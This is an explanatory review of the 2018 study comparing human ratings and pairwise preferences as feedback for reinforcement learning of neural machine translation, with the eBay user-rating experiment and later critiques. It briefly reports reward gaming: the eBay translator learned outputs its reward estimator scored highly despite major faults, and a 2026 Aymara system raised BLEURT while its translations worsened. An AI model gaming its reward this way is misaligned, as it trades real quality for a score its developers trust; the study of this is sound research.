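# Ratings or comparisons: the 2018 study of human bandit feedback for neural machine translation

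## What problem was the 2018 study meant to solve?

Machine translation systems learn mostly from sentences that people have already translated, but they can also learn from people's judgements of the translations they produce. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared scores on a five-point scale with choices between two translations, and used both kinds of judgement to train a German-to-English system. Raters were about equally consistent in the two formats, and the scores were more useful in training. Developers of large language models later faced the same choice of format when they took up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using rewards derived from human judgements.

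### Judgements in place of references

A neural translation system is a network that assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. An encoder turns the source sentence x into a series of vectors. A decoder then produces the translation y one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, given the source and the words produced so far. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

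p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Standard training uses a large set of sentences paired with human translations, called references, and adjusts the network's weights to make the references more probable. The 2018 study started with a system trained on 5.9 million such pairs.

Reference translations take skill and money to produce, and the large free collections come from places like parliaments and news sites. A shop that wants its product titles in Spanish will find few suitable references, but it does have users. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, points out that users know far less about translation than professionals do but may still be able to tell whether an output makes sense or served its purpose. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) argue in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated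 Human Feedback* that even paid bilinguals can rate a translation much faster than they can write one. Facebook and eBay were already showing users a five-star rating scale next to translated text.

Suppose a system translates the German headline "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" as "Strong thunderstorm over the capital", and a reader gives it four stars. This rating is bandit feedback, a judgement of the one output the system produced, with no correct answer given and no alternatives judged. It doesn't show that the reader took off a star for "strong", or that "heavy" would have been better. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where a gambler sees the payout of the lever pulled but never learns what the other levers would have paid. For a sentence of twenty words and a vocabulary of 50,000, Nguyen and colleagues put the number of possible outputs at about 10⁹⁴,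 and the system can test only one of them.

The four stars are a rating, or cardinal feedback. In the 2018 study, the scale ran from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A reader who instead sees "Strong thunderstorm over the capital" beside "Violent weather over the main city" and picks the first is giving a pairwise preference, or ordinal feedback. Participants in the study could also answer "no preference".

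Asking for a comparison departs from strict bandit feedback because the rater has to see a second translation. In *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, Stefan Riezler called it unrealistic to expect a user of a commercial system to judge more than the single output shown. The 2018 study nevertheless uses the term "bandit feedback" for both formats. A deployed product can collect ratings during normal use, but comparisons are easier to imagine with recruited raters.

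Human judgements will always be scarce compared with the number training needs. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out outputs and shifts towards those that earn a high reward, needs a score for every new translation it tries. One remedy is a reward estimator (later work calls it a reward model), a second model that learns from human judgements to score new outputs. After training on a few hundred rated translations, it could score a new one, such as "Heavy storm over the capital", without anyone reading it.

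Researchers also need to measure whether the translator improved, and for this they mostly use automatic comparisons with a reference. BLEU counts how many of the output's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Take "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" as the reference. "Strong thunderstorm over the capital" matches 4 of 5 single words, 3 of 4 pairs, 2 of 3 triples and 1 of 2 runs of four, which gives

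(4/5 · 3/4 · 2/3 · 1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.67,

or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A perfectly serviceable translation has lost a third of its score over one adjective.

Standard BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set. Sentence-BLEU applies the formula to one sentence, as here, and needs a correction called smoothing. Without smoothing, "Heavy storm over the capital" would score zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Replacing "strong" with "heavy" is one edit in five words, so the TER is 0.2, or 20 on the scale of 100. Higher BLEU and lower TER scores are better.

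### What simulations had shown by 2017

Before 2018, bandit learning for translation had worked only with simulated feedback. Researchers took sentences that had reference translations, hid the references from the learner, and used a formula such as sentence-BLEU to simulate a user's feedback. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) did this in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, with a pre-neural system that learned to re-rank candidate translations.

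The basic procedure stayed much the same afterwards. The system samples a translation ỹ, receives a score r for it, and changes its weights in the direction

(r − r̄) · ∇ log p(ỹ | x),

where r̄ is the running average of earlier scores. A translation that scores above the average becomes more probable and one that scores below it becomes less so. In Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, this method took a French-to-English network trained on parliamentary proceedings and adapted it to new material. It gained up to 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. Subtracting the average was worth about one of those points.

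Researchers also tested preferences from simulated judges, with mixed results. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) got their best BLEU score for pre-neural translation from pairwise feedback, which raised it from 26.5 to 27.3. Pairwise learning also took only 115,000 training steps, while the two methods that used numerical scores took 281,000 and 370,000. In the neural experiments a year later, pairwise learning gained at most 1.79 points on news commentary and 0.26 on the talks, much less than learning from scores. This may be partly because of how the pairs were made. The second translation differed from ordinary samples by a single deliberately unlikely word, which perhaps left little to learn from.

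These simulations could not show whether ratings or comparisons suit people better. A simulated preference came from subtracting one automatic score from another, so it was exactly as consistent as the scores. The case for comparisons rested on the belief that people find them easier than ratings, and Sokolov and colleagues cited a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone to support it.

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing realistic raters. They distorted the simulated scores in three ways before giving them to the learner. Rounding the scores to six or more levels did no harm, and making the simulated rater harsh or generous did little, except at the harshest setting. Random variation did the most harm. When it matched the variation the researchers had measured among crowdworkers rating 7,200 translations, the gain from training fell by about 30%. These results were encouraging,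 but on average every simulated rater still scored a better translation at least as high as a worse one, and none based its scores on something other than translation quality.

Outside translation, researchers had already trained systems on real human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent to maximise it. With 700 comparisons they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. They reported from experience that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their experiment with the two kinds of feedback used an artificial judge with access to the true reward, so it gave evidence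 about which signal is easier to fit but did not test human consistency. Comparisons worked much better than scores for robotics, and neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

### The eBay ratings

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes the first attempt to train a neural translator on real users' judgements, which went badly. Visitors to eBay's Spanish site could hover over a translated product title to see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Users left about 148,000 ratings on 69,412 titles. After the researchers averaged the ratings for each title, more than half the titles had a perfect five.

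The researchers first checked the users' star ratings against bilingual annotators. Three annotators re-rated 1,000 titles, and their average scores had no correlation with the users' averages (−0.05, on a scale where 1 is the same ranking and 0 is no relation). One title for bean seeds averaged 1.0 from users and 4.66 from the annotators. The annotators hardly agreed among themselves either (Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so their scores were an unreliable standard. Three other annotators looked at 2,000 user ratings and said whether they agreed with them. They were more consistent (kappa 0.45), and a majority of them endorsed 42.3% of the ratings, mostly the high ones. Product titles are strings of keywords, which makes them hard to grade. It was also impossible to tell whether a user who gave one star was complaining about the translation, the photograph,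 the product or a late parcel.

The researchers started with an English-to-Spanish network that had not been trained on product titles. They could not let it try out translations on customers, so they trained it on the log of translations from eBay's production system. The method raised the probability of logged translations in proportion to their reward. It also rescaled the probabilities within each small batch, so that the network could not do well just by making everything in the log more likely. As a control, they shuffled the ratings so that each title had a rating meant for another, and trained again. They ran the same pair of experiments with simulated feedback.

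| Feedback used in training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Users' star ratings | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| The same ratings, shuffled | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Simulated ratings (sentence-BLEU) | 30.19 | 56.28 |
| Simulated ratings, shuffled | 28.20 | 57.89 |

Shuffling the ratings keeps the translations and the overall spread of stars but breaks the link between them. This eliminated the whole gain when the ratings were simulated but made no difference to BLEU when they were real, so with this method the real ratings were indistinguishable from noise.

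Adding a reward estimator did not improve the results. The estimator's predictions correlated at only 0.12 with held-out star ratings, compared with 0.88 for a similar network trained on simulated scores. A translation model trained with the estimator earned a higher estimated reward, but its BLEU score stayed at 28.41 and its TER got worse, rising from 57.58 to 64.25. The estimator gave high scores to translations with major faults, and the model learned to produce translations that the estimator scored highly.

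The network did improve when the researchers ignored the star ratings and treated the logged translations as if they were references, which raised BLEU to 34.47. Keeping only the five-star titles gave 34.35 and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, but these differences were not significant. The gain came from examples of how the production system translates titles, regardless of how users rated them.

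Implicit feedback from search did somewhat better. A Spanish-speaking user types a query, eBay translates it, finds products, and shows their titles in Spanish, and the user clicks on one. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in a clicked title that matched the user's query. This raised the share of query words recovered from 45.96% for the baseline to 68.12%, and BLEU to 34.52. Most of the BLEU gain again came from imitation, since training on the same logged translations without the query reward already reached 34.39. The reward had a clearer effect on the recovery of query words, as imitation alone recovered 63.21% of them.

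The 2018 reliability study took the two-point gap between learning from real and simulated star ratings as proof that unreliable judgements were to blame. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the ratings differed in two other ways. The simulated ratings were for a different set of titles, translated by the baseline network itself, while the real ratings were for another system's translations, which are harder to learn from. The simulated ratings also came from nearly the same metric as the final test. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

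Still, the shuffled ratings made it hard to blame the learning algorithm alone. The raters and the form they filled in might also have been at fault. For their next experiment, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler recruited university students fluent in German and English instead of using online shoppers' ratings. One group rated translated sentences from TED talks, and another compared them. The researchers wanted to know which kind of judgement people give more reliably, which kind a reward estimator can learn from with only 800 translations, and whether the resulting scores would improve the translation system.

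## Do people rate translations more consistently than they compare them?

Translation researchers had argued about this long before 2018. In 2006, the first WMT campaign, an evaluation in which research groups enter their translation systems, asked participants to score outputs for adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. Rankings were the official WMT measure from 2008 to 2016, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). The ranking method came from Vilar and colleagues. According to the online bibliography *Manual Metrics*, they argued in 2007 that annotators agree more with each other and with themselves when they compare systems in pairs. In 2013, Graham and colleagues argued for scores on a scale of 1 to 100, which they said removed differences between individual judges. Anyone planning a study in 2018 had some reason to expect comparisons to be more consistent.

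### The rating task

Kreutzer and colleagues translated German TED talks into English with two systems, the general one they wanted to improve and one with extra training on TED talks. They kept sentences that the systems translated differently and whose reference translations were 20 to 40 words long. From these they picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but far apart on chrF, a metric based on the short runs of characters a translation shares with the reference. A wide gap in quality should make a pair easier to compare, and it also gives people who score single translations some clearly good and clearly bad ones.

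Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time, and fourteen others chose between the two translations in each pair. Both groups saw the German sentence but no reference translation, because a real user would not have one. The instructions did not define a good translation.

To find out whether people agreed with themselves, the researchers repeated 100 of the pairs, never within the same section. One group rated 1,000 translations in five sections of 200, and the other compared 500 pairs in five sections of 100. Both groups had the same amount to read, but the second gave half as many answers. Each person's self-consistency score is therefore based on 200 repeated items for ratings and 100 for comparisons.

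### Krippendorff's alpha

Two people who both give nearly every translation a 3 will agree most of the time without having judged anything. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by comparing the disagreement between people with the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between the values that people gave to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two values in the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. For ratings, the disagreement between two values is the square of their difference.

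Suppose rater A gives three translations 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives them 3, 4 and 5. They are one point apart on every translation, so D_o is 1. The six scores can form 15 pairs, and the squared differences of those pairs add up to 33, so D_e is 33/15 = 2.2. Alpha is then

1 − 1/2.2 ≈ 0.55.

Alpha is low even though the two raters put the translations in exactly the same order, because B scores each one a point higher. Normalising the ratings is meant to remove this kind of difference. If we subtract each rater's own mean, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1, the observed disagreement disappears, and alpha rises to 1.

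It is unclear which normalisation the researchers used. Their paper refers to Z-scores, which would mean subtracting each rater's mean and then dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Kreutzer's dissertation also uses the term "Z-scores", but the formula there only subtracts the mean. The two methods give different results when one rater uses more of the scale than another. If A gives 2, 3 and 4 while B gives 1, 3 and 5, their ratings still differ after subtracting the means, but full Z-scores make them identical. The individual ratings are public in Heidelberg University's *HumanMT* collection, so anyone can compute alpha both ways.

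Preferences have no overall level to subtract. The researchers also had to measure agreement on them with a different version of alpha, which treats the answers as ranks and sets the distance between them according to how often people used each one. The choice of version alone can change the result. In Krippendorff's worked example, the same data have an alpha of 0.849 when the values are treated as points on a scale and 0.815 when they are treated as ranks. A difference of a few hundredths between the alphas for ratings and comparisons therefore means little.

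### Agreement before filtering

People agreed with each other almost equally in the two formats, with an alpha of 0.2308 for ratings and 0.2385 for comparisons. Both figures are low. People disagreed about three-quarters as much as they would have by chance, and social scientists commonly discard data with an alpha below 0.667. Kreutzer points out that scores this low are within the usual range for judgements of machine translation.

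Normalising the ratings raised their alpha to 0.2820. To test the differences, the researchers calculated alpha for every pair of people within each group and ran an analysis of variance, which checks whether the group averages differ by more than chance would explain. The averages did differ (F(2, 328) = 6.399, p < 0.01), but a follow-up test found a significant difference only between the raw and the normalised ratings. Neither differed significantly from the comparisons.

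Even that test probably overstates the evidence, because an ordinary analysis of variance treats all 331 alphas as independent. They came from only 30 people, each of whom belongs to many pairs, and the raw and normalised alphas came from the same 16 raters.

People agreed with themselves more than with each other, and the comparers were more self-consistent than the raters, with an average alpha of 0.5085 against 0.4014. Normalising the ratings doesn't change the raters' figure, since it measures each person against their own earlier scores. The researchers suggest that a second translation gives people more cues for a consistent judgement. The difference was not significant (p = 0.1625), but the groups were small and people varied a lot within each. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the comparers' advantage of roughly −0.04 to 0.26, so the study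 could easily have missed a real and fairly large advantage.

### What people found hard

After the task, the participants scored its difficulty from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Comparing averaged 5.69 and rating averaged 4.8, so the comparers found their task slightly easier. The raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other and judging long sentences that had only a few errors, but essential ones. The comparers struggled when two translations were similar, or similarly bad. Both groups complained about German sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense.

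Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, in *Supplementary Material for "Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback"*, list some of the items on which people agreed most and least. One of the most disputed ratings was for "Find out how you would survive." This is good English and an accurate translation of the first German sentence, but the system left out the second, which says that most players kept the habits they had learned in the game. Raters have to decide for themselves how to score half a translation, because a five-point scale doesn't specify that.

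When comparing pairs, every rater preferred "I gave my usual talk" to "I thought my usual talk". They split over two versions of a sentence about pension-style plans, "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" and "offered people anything between two to 59 different funds". The published mean and standard deviation imply that eight people chose the second version, six chose the first, and nobody answered "no preference". When raters pick one of two translations this similar, they disagree a lot over a small difference. If everyone had answered "no preference", the result would still not have shown whether both translations were good or both were bad.

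### Removing raters and removing items

Kreutzer and colleagues next tested two filters for discarding some of the judgements, a common practice in crowdsourcing. The first removed people whose self-consistency fell below a threshold. The second removed the items on which people's answers varied most, while keeping at least 70% of the items.

| Judgements | People | Agreement with others (α) | Agreement with oneself (mean α) |
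|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, raw | 16 | 0.2308 | 0.4014 |
| Ratings, normalised | 16 | 0.2820 | 0.4014 |
| Normalised, inconsistent raters removed | 8 | 0.5059 | 0.5527 |
| Normalised, disputed items removed | 16 | 0.3236 | 0.3845 |
| Comparisons | 14 | 0.2385 | 0.5085 |
| Comparisons, inconsistent people removed | 5 | 0.3912 | 0.7264 |
| Comparisons, disputed items removed | 14 | 0.3519 | 0.5718 |

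Removing inconsistent people improved agreement between raters most for the ratings, which is the best case for ratings in the reliability study. The filter uses only a person's agreement with themselves, while the outcome is their agreement with others, so the result isn't circular. Agreement on the ratings also improved sooner as the researchers raised the self-consistency threshold. They attributed this to the larger number of raters with poor self-consistency, whose removal had more effect.

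The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The researchers used a threshold of 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons, which left eight raters (half the group) and five comparers (about a third). Five comparers form only 10 pairs, compared with 28 for the raters, so one unusual comparer could shift the comparison figure considerably. The researchers tested only the unfiltered figures for significance.

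The five remaining comparers were much more consistent with themselves than the eight remaining raters were (0.73 against 0.55), but they agreed less with each other. Perhaps their tastes were steady but different. For instance, one might always have preferred the more natural English and another the more literal translation. Repeating questions to the same person can't reveal such a difference.

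The second filter reverses the order, making comparisons slightly more consistent than ratings. But removing the items that people disagree about is bound to raise agreement, so neither figure is much evidence of how reliable the original judgements were. The result does suggest that a good part of the comparers' disagreement came from particular pairs, which fits their complaints that some translations were too similar.

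### Turning ratings into preferences

Kreutzer's dissertation adds two analyses that measure both formats in the same way. Every rater had scored both translations in each pair separately, so Kreutzer could infer a preference for the higher-scored one, or a tie if the scores were equal. Raters agreed with each other on these inferred preferences about as well as the people who compared translations directly (0.2569 against 0.2385), but they agreed with themselves much less than those people did (0.2800 against 0.5085).

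That is the biggest difference between the formats before any filtering, and it favours comparisons. It is nearly four times its standard error, judging by the published standard deviations, although the dissertation reports no test of it. The likely reason is that a preference inferred from ratings depends on two separate scores. If a rater gives two translations 4 and 3 the first time and 3 and 3 the second, only one score has changed by a point, but the preference has become a tie. The conversion puts ratings at a disadvantage because it discards how far apart the scores were. Still, someone who only wants to know which of two translations is better will get a more consistent answer by asking raters to compare them.

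The second analysis used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effect of the format from the effects of particular sentences and judges. Kreutzer coded each judgement as 1 if it favoured the TED-trained system, −1 if it favoured the general system, and 0 for a tie. The variance was 0.038 between sentences and only 0.002 between judges, so the choice of sentence mattered far more than the choice of judge. The variance between judges reflects only each judge's overall leaning towards one system, and two judges with the same leaning can still disagree about most sentences.

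Four comparers favoured the general system on average. The one who favoured it most was also the least self-consistent of the raters, with an alpha of 0.10. That inconsistency looks more like carelessness or confusion than an unusual taste.

In the model, people also favoured the TED-trained system significantly less when they compared translations than when they rated them. The dissertation gives a starting value of 0.03 and a change of −0.40 for comparisons, which add up to −0.37. That would be a clear preference for the general system, but the dissertation reports that people comparing translations still preferred the TED-trained one. There may be a misprint, so the size of the effect is best left aside.

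For one passage, the general system produced only "I have a plan for it." and dropped a sentence about persuading people to spend more time playing games, while the TED-trained system translated both. People who compared the two strongly favoured the complete version. The short translation might seem adequate on its own, but the omission is obvious beside the full one. So the format can change which translation people favour, as well as how consistently they favour it. Measures of agreement don't capture this, because raters who all overlook the same omission will still agree.

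### How later work has retold the result

The abstract and conclusion of the 2018 paper both call the reliability of the two formats "comparable". Kreutzer's dissertation uses the same word, and its final chapter says comparisons performed "only slightly weaker".

Later accounts are less cautious. In the 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, Riezler wrote that ratings had the higher inter-rater reliability, "contrary to common belief", though he explained that this was after normalising and filtering. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) reports alphas of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, and concludes that the common assumption that comparisons are easier to judge was false for machine translation. Those alphas are for the eight most consistent raters and the five most consistent comparers.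 The paper also links the 0.39 to the removal of disputed items, but it came from removing the less consistent participants. Removing items gave 0.35 for comparisons and 0.32 for ratings, making comparisons the more reliable of the two. The participants themselves scored comparing as the easier task.

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) cite the study as showing that pairwise preferences are less reliable than five-point ratings, but they give no figures and don't mention the filters. They use this as a reason to get preferences from post-editing, where a translator corrects a machine's output and so presumably prefers the corrected version. Their method may be good anyway, since it doesn't depend on how well ratings would have worked.

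The students who rated translations agreed with each other about as much as those who compared them, but there are too few data to rule out a moderate difference either way. The figures of 0.51 and 0.39 support only the narrower claim that the most consistent half of the raters agreed with each other more than the most consistent third of the comparers did. What evidence there is on self-consistency favours comparisons. Ratings do have one practical advantage, since a researcher can correct for a harsh or generous rater afterwards. A firmer answer would need the same people to do both tasks, because a difference between the formats may just reflect differences between the sixteen students in one group and the fourteen in the other.

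## Which kind of judgement trained the better reward estimator and translation system?

Ratings trained the better estimator and translation system. The estimator trained on ratings ranked new translations more accurately than the one trained on preferences, and it raised the translation system's BLEU score by 1.1 points, compared with 0.8 for the other estimator. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute this to reliability, arguing that more consistent judgements produce a better estimator, which in turn produces a better translation system. The experiments provide much weaker evidence for this explanation than for the results themselves.

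### Two ways to learn a score

For the ratings, the researchers normalised each person's scores, averaged them across raters, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. Each of the 800 translations then had one target score r. The estimator produces its own score r̂, and training reduces the mean squared error:

L = (1/n) · Σ (r(yᵢ) − r̂(yᵢ))²

If a translation's target is 0.8 and the estimator gives it 0.6, the squared error is 0.04.

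Preferences supply no target score, so the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one translation to the other:

P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp r̂(y₁) / (exp r̂(y₁) + exp r̂(y₂))

Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.35), or 0.62. Training compares this probability with Q, the share of people who actually chose each translation. The loss for one pair is

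−Q(y₁ ≻ y₂) · log P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) − Q(y₂ ≻ y₁) · log P̂(y₂ ≻ y₁).

If ten people chose the first translation and four chose the second, the loss is lowest when P̂ is 10/14, or 0.71. The gap of 0.5 between the two scores is then too small, so training widens it towards 0.92.

This scheme handles "no preference" answers awkwardly. In the formula Kreutzer gives, they count for neither translation, so they only reduce the weight of the pair. If two people chose the first translation and the other twelve had no preference, training would still push the scores apart.

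The Bradley-Terry loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore train an estimator to judge which of two translations of the same sentence is better, but not whether the translation of one sentence is better than the translation of another. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, had to add a penalty to this type of loss because their network kept raising all its scores.

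### The network and the auxiliary data

Both estimators use the same kind of network. It splits the German sentence and the English translation into word fragments, represents each fragment as a list of numbers, and processes each sentence in both directions. Filters then scan the combined result for patterns between 2 and 15 positions long, with 50 filters for each length. The network keeps only the strongest response from each filter, and a final layer turns the resulting 700 numbers into a score.

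Eight hundred examples are very few for a network like this. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore took 10,000 German sentences from the general system's training material, had the system produce nine translations of each, and scored all 90,000 against the references with sentence-BLEU. During training, each small batch had a 0.8 probability of coming from this auxiliary set, which contained no human judgements. Kreutzer says the extra data stopped the network from memorising the few human judgements and kept the estimator in line with BLEU, the metric the researchers would use on the final system. The estimator in the eBay study had drifted away from BLEU.

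To train the preference estimator, the researchers compared the sentence-BLEU scores of two translations of the same sentence. They presumably used the formula from their simulations, which puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry equation. Because sentence-BLEU runs only from 0 to 1, this formula produces weak preferences. A translation that scores 1 gets a preference of only 0.73 over one that scores 0, and two translations that score 0.4 and 0.3 get 0.52 and 0.48.

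These auxiliary labels also conflict with the human ones. When all fourteen people choose the same translation, the loss pushes the two scores apart without limit, whereas the auxiliary labels never require a gap larger than 1. The rating estimator did not have this conflict, because its human and automatic targets both ranged from 0 to 1.

### How well the estimators ranked new translations

The researchers tested the estimators on 1,314 other translations of TED talks. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of the translations by estimated reward with their order by TER. Lower TER is better, so a good estimator has a negative correlation, and −1 would be a perfect match. For comparison, they trained estimators on judgements simulated from sentence-BLEU scores for the same 800 translations.

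| Judgements used in training | Rating estimator | Preference estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −0.2571 | −0.1307 |
| Human | −0.2193 | −0.1310 |
| Human, inconsistent people removed | −0.2341 | −0.1255 |

All six correlations are weak. With 1,314 translations, each has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the gap between ratings and preferences is probably not due to chance, but the differences within each column may be. The researchers report one figure per estimator, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if they trained the same network again. The dissertation's table attributes the last preference figure to removing disputed items, but the text of both the paper and the dissertation describes removing participants.

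The researchers defined learnability as how well an estimator approximates human judgements, but TER measures the distance from a single reference translation. An estimator that had learned human judgements perfectly would still do badly on any good translation worded differently from the reference. A more direct test would have used ratings kept back from training, as the eBay study did.

The test may also favour the rating estimator because it ranks translations of different sentences together, while the preference estimator was trained only to compare translations of the same sentence. A preference estimator could pick the better translation of every sentence and still correlate poorly with TER across the whole set, because its training didn't make scores comparable between sentences. Counting how often each estimator picked the better of two translations of the same sentence would have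 been fairer.

### Training the translator

The researchers then used the estimators to adapt the general translation system to TED talks. Their method, REINFORCE, tries to maximise the expected reward

R(θ) = E[r(y)],

where θ stands for the translation system's weights and the average runs over source sentences and the translations the system might produce. For each German sentence, the system sampled five translations, the estimator scored them, and training adjusted the weights as in the earlier simulations.

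The temperature setting controls how far sampled translations stray from the system's most probable output. The researchers set it to 0.5, which squares the probability of each possible next word and then rescales, so probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. They wanted to avoid translations unlike any that the estimator had learned from, since its scores for those could be badly wrong.

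In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system translating into Central Aymara learned to score highly on BLEURT, a learned metric, while its translations got worse and their chrF++ scores fell sharply.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the system without an estimator, directly on the log of 800 translations, as in the eBay study. They used the average human rating of each translation as its reward and drew no new samples.

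| Training | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (general system) | 27.0 |
| Directly on the log, human ratings | 27.5 |
| Directly on the log, simulated ratings | 27.5 |
| Preference estimator, human judgements | 27.8 |
| Preference estimator, simulated judgements | 27.8 |
| Rating estimator, human judgements | 28.1 |
| Rating estimator, human, inconsistent raters removed | 28.1 |
| Rating estimator, simulated judgements | 28.2 |
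| Unlimited simulated rewards, no estimator | 32.5 |
| Reference translations (supervised training) | 34.3 |

Every method improved significantly on the baseline, and two other automatic metrics, METEOR and BEER, showed the same pattern. The paper calls the rating estimator's gain "significantly higher" than the preference estimator's, but the significance tests in its table only compare each system with the baseline. The gap of 0.3 points is larger than the variation between three repeated runs, but those runs probably all used the same pair of estimators, so they don't show whether the gap would remain with newly trained ones.

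A gain of 1.1 points from 800 rated translations is useful, especially after the failure at eBay. It is about 15% of the 7.3 points that reference translations would have added. The simulated estimator did hardly better than the human one, so noise in the ratings limited the system far less than having to use an estimate learned from 800 examples instead of a true score for every sample.

The ratings may have contributed little to the half-point gain from the log. Half of the logged translations came from the system with extra training on TED talks, so the general system could have improved just by imitating them. Training with human ratings and with simulated ratings gave the same BLEU score, as expected if the gain came from imitation. Giving every logged translation the same reward would have tested this.

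### Does reliability explain the advantage of ratings?

Kreutzer and colleagues write that their results complete the argument that more reliable judgements lead to better reward estimates, and those to better translation. The main difficulty for this argument is that ratings also beat preferences in the simulated judgements, which contain no human inconsistency. The gap there was 0.13 in correlation and 0.4 BLEU points, compared with 0.09 and 0.3 for the human judgements, and unreliable judges can't have caused it. The simulation is an imperfect control, since its preferences were all limited to the range 0.27 to 0.73. But human preferences had no such limit, and the estimator trained on them did no better.

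The amount of data is a simpler explanation. The raters gave 16,000 ratings, while the comparers made 7,000 comparisons. After averaging, the rating estimator had 800 human targets and the preference estimator had 400. Kreutzer finds the preference estimator's weakness unsurprising, because one preference has to inform the scores of two translations. Both groups read the same amount of text, so the extra data is a real advantage of ratings, but it would exist even if the two groups were equally reliable.

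Filtering offers another test of the argument. Removing the less consistent raters greatly improved agreement, but the correlation with TER improved by only 0.015 and BLEU stayed the same. Averaging probably explains why. The estimator never saw individual ratings, only averages, and much of the noise in individual ratings cancels out in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula from psychometrics gives the reliability of an average over k judges as

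kα / (1 + (k − 1)α),

if we treat alpha as the reliability of one judge. Sixteen raters with an alpha of 0.28 give an average with a reliability of 0.86, and the eight most consistent raters give 0.89. For comparisons, filtering takes the figure from 0.81 down to 0.76, because five people remain out of fourteen. These are rough estimates, but they fit the small rise in the rating estimator's correlation and the small fall in the preference estimator's. They also put the unfiltered averages for the two formats close together, at 0.86 and 0.81, which is unlikely to account for one estimator doing so much better than the other.

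So the study was poorly suited to detecting an effect of individual raters' reliability. Their reliability would matter much more in a deployed product, where most translations get a rating from one person at most.

The auxiliary data makes the contribution of the human judgements even harder to determine. The published tables include no estimator trained on the 90,000 automatic scores alone, which might have raised BLEU by nearly as much because it would have learned from BLEU. They also include no run with shuffled ratings, the control that had exposed the problem with eBay's stars. Since the auxiliary labels gave a weaker signal for preferences than for ratings, some of the gap between the formats could come from data that no person judged. Tan and Monz later used far more data and a pretrained network and got better results from a pairwise loss than from regression, so the 2018 ranking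 of the two losses does not hold in general.

Finally, nobody read the adapted system's translations and compared them with the original ones. The rise in BLEU makes a collapse like the one with Central Aymara unlikely, but readers may not notice a gain of one point. Automatic scores and human ratings can differ even for much stronger systems. The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, tuned a language model for translation with further supervised training and then reinforcement learning. For English to German, the error score from MetricX, an automatic metric that was also one of the rewards, fell from 1.63 to 1.19. Professional translators found the tuned model no better than the original on that language pair, although they found fewer errors in seven of the ten pairs they checked.

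Kreutzer's dissertation is more cautious than the paper about whether more reliable feedback leads to larger improvements. It says there is evidence that it can, but that the general relation between the two "remains open".

### The dispute over reinforcement learning for translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, published a year after the study, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether rewards were responsible for such gains. They trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

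They attribute this to a "peakiness effect", in which training makes the system more confident in the outputs it already prefers. If every sample gets a reward of 1, training makes every sampled word more probable, and most sampled words are ones the system already favoured. These changes would cancel out over all possible samples, but training draws only a few. A more confident system can score higher on BLEU without having learned anything about translation quality.

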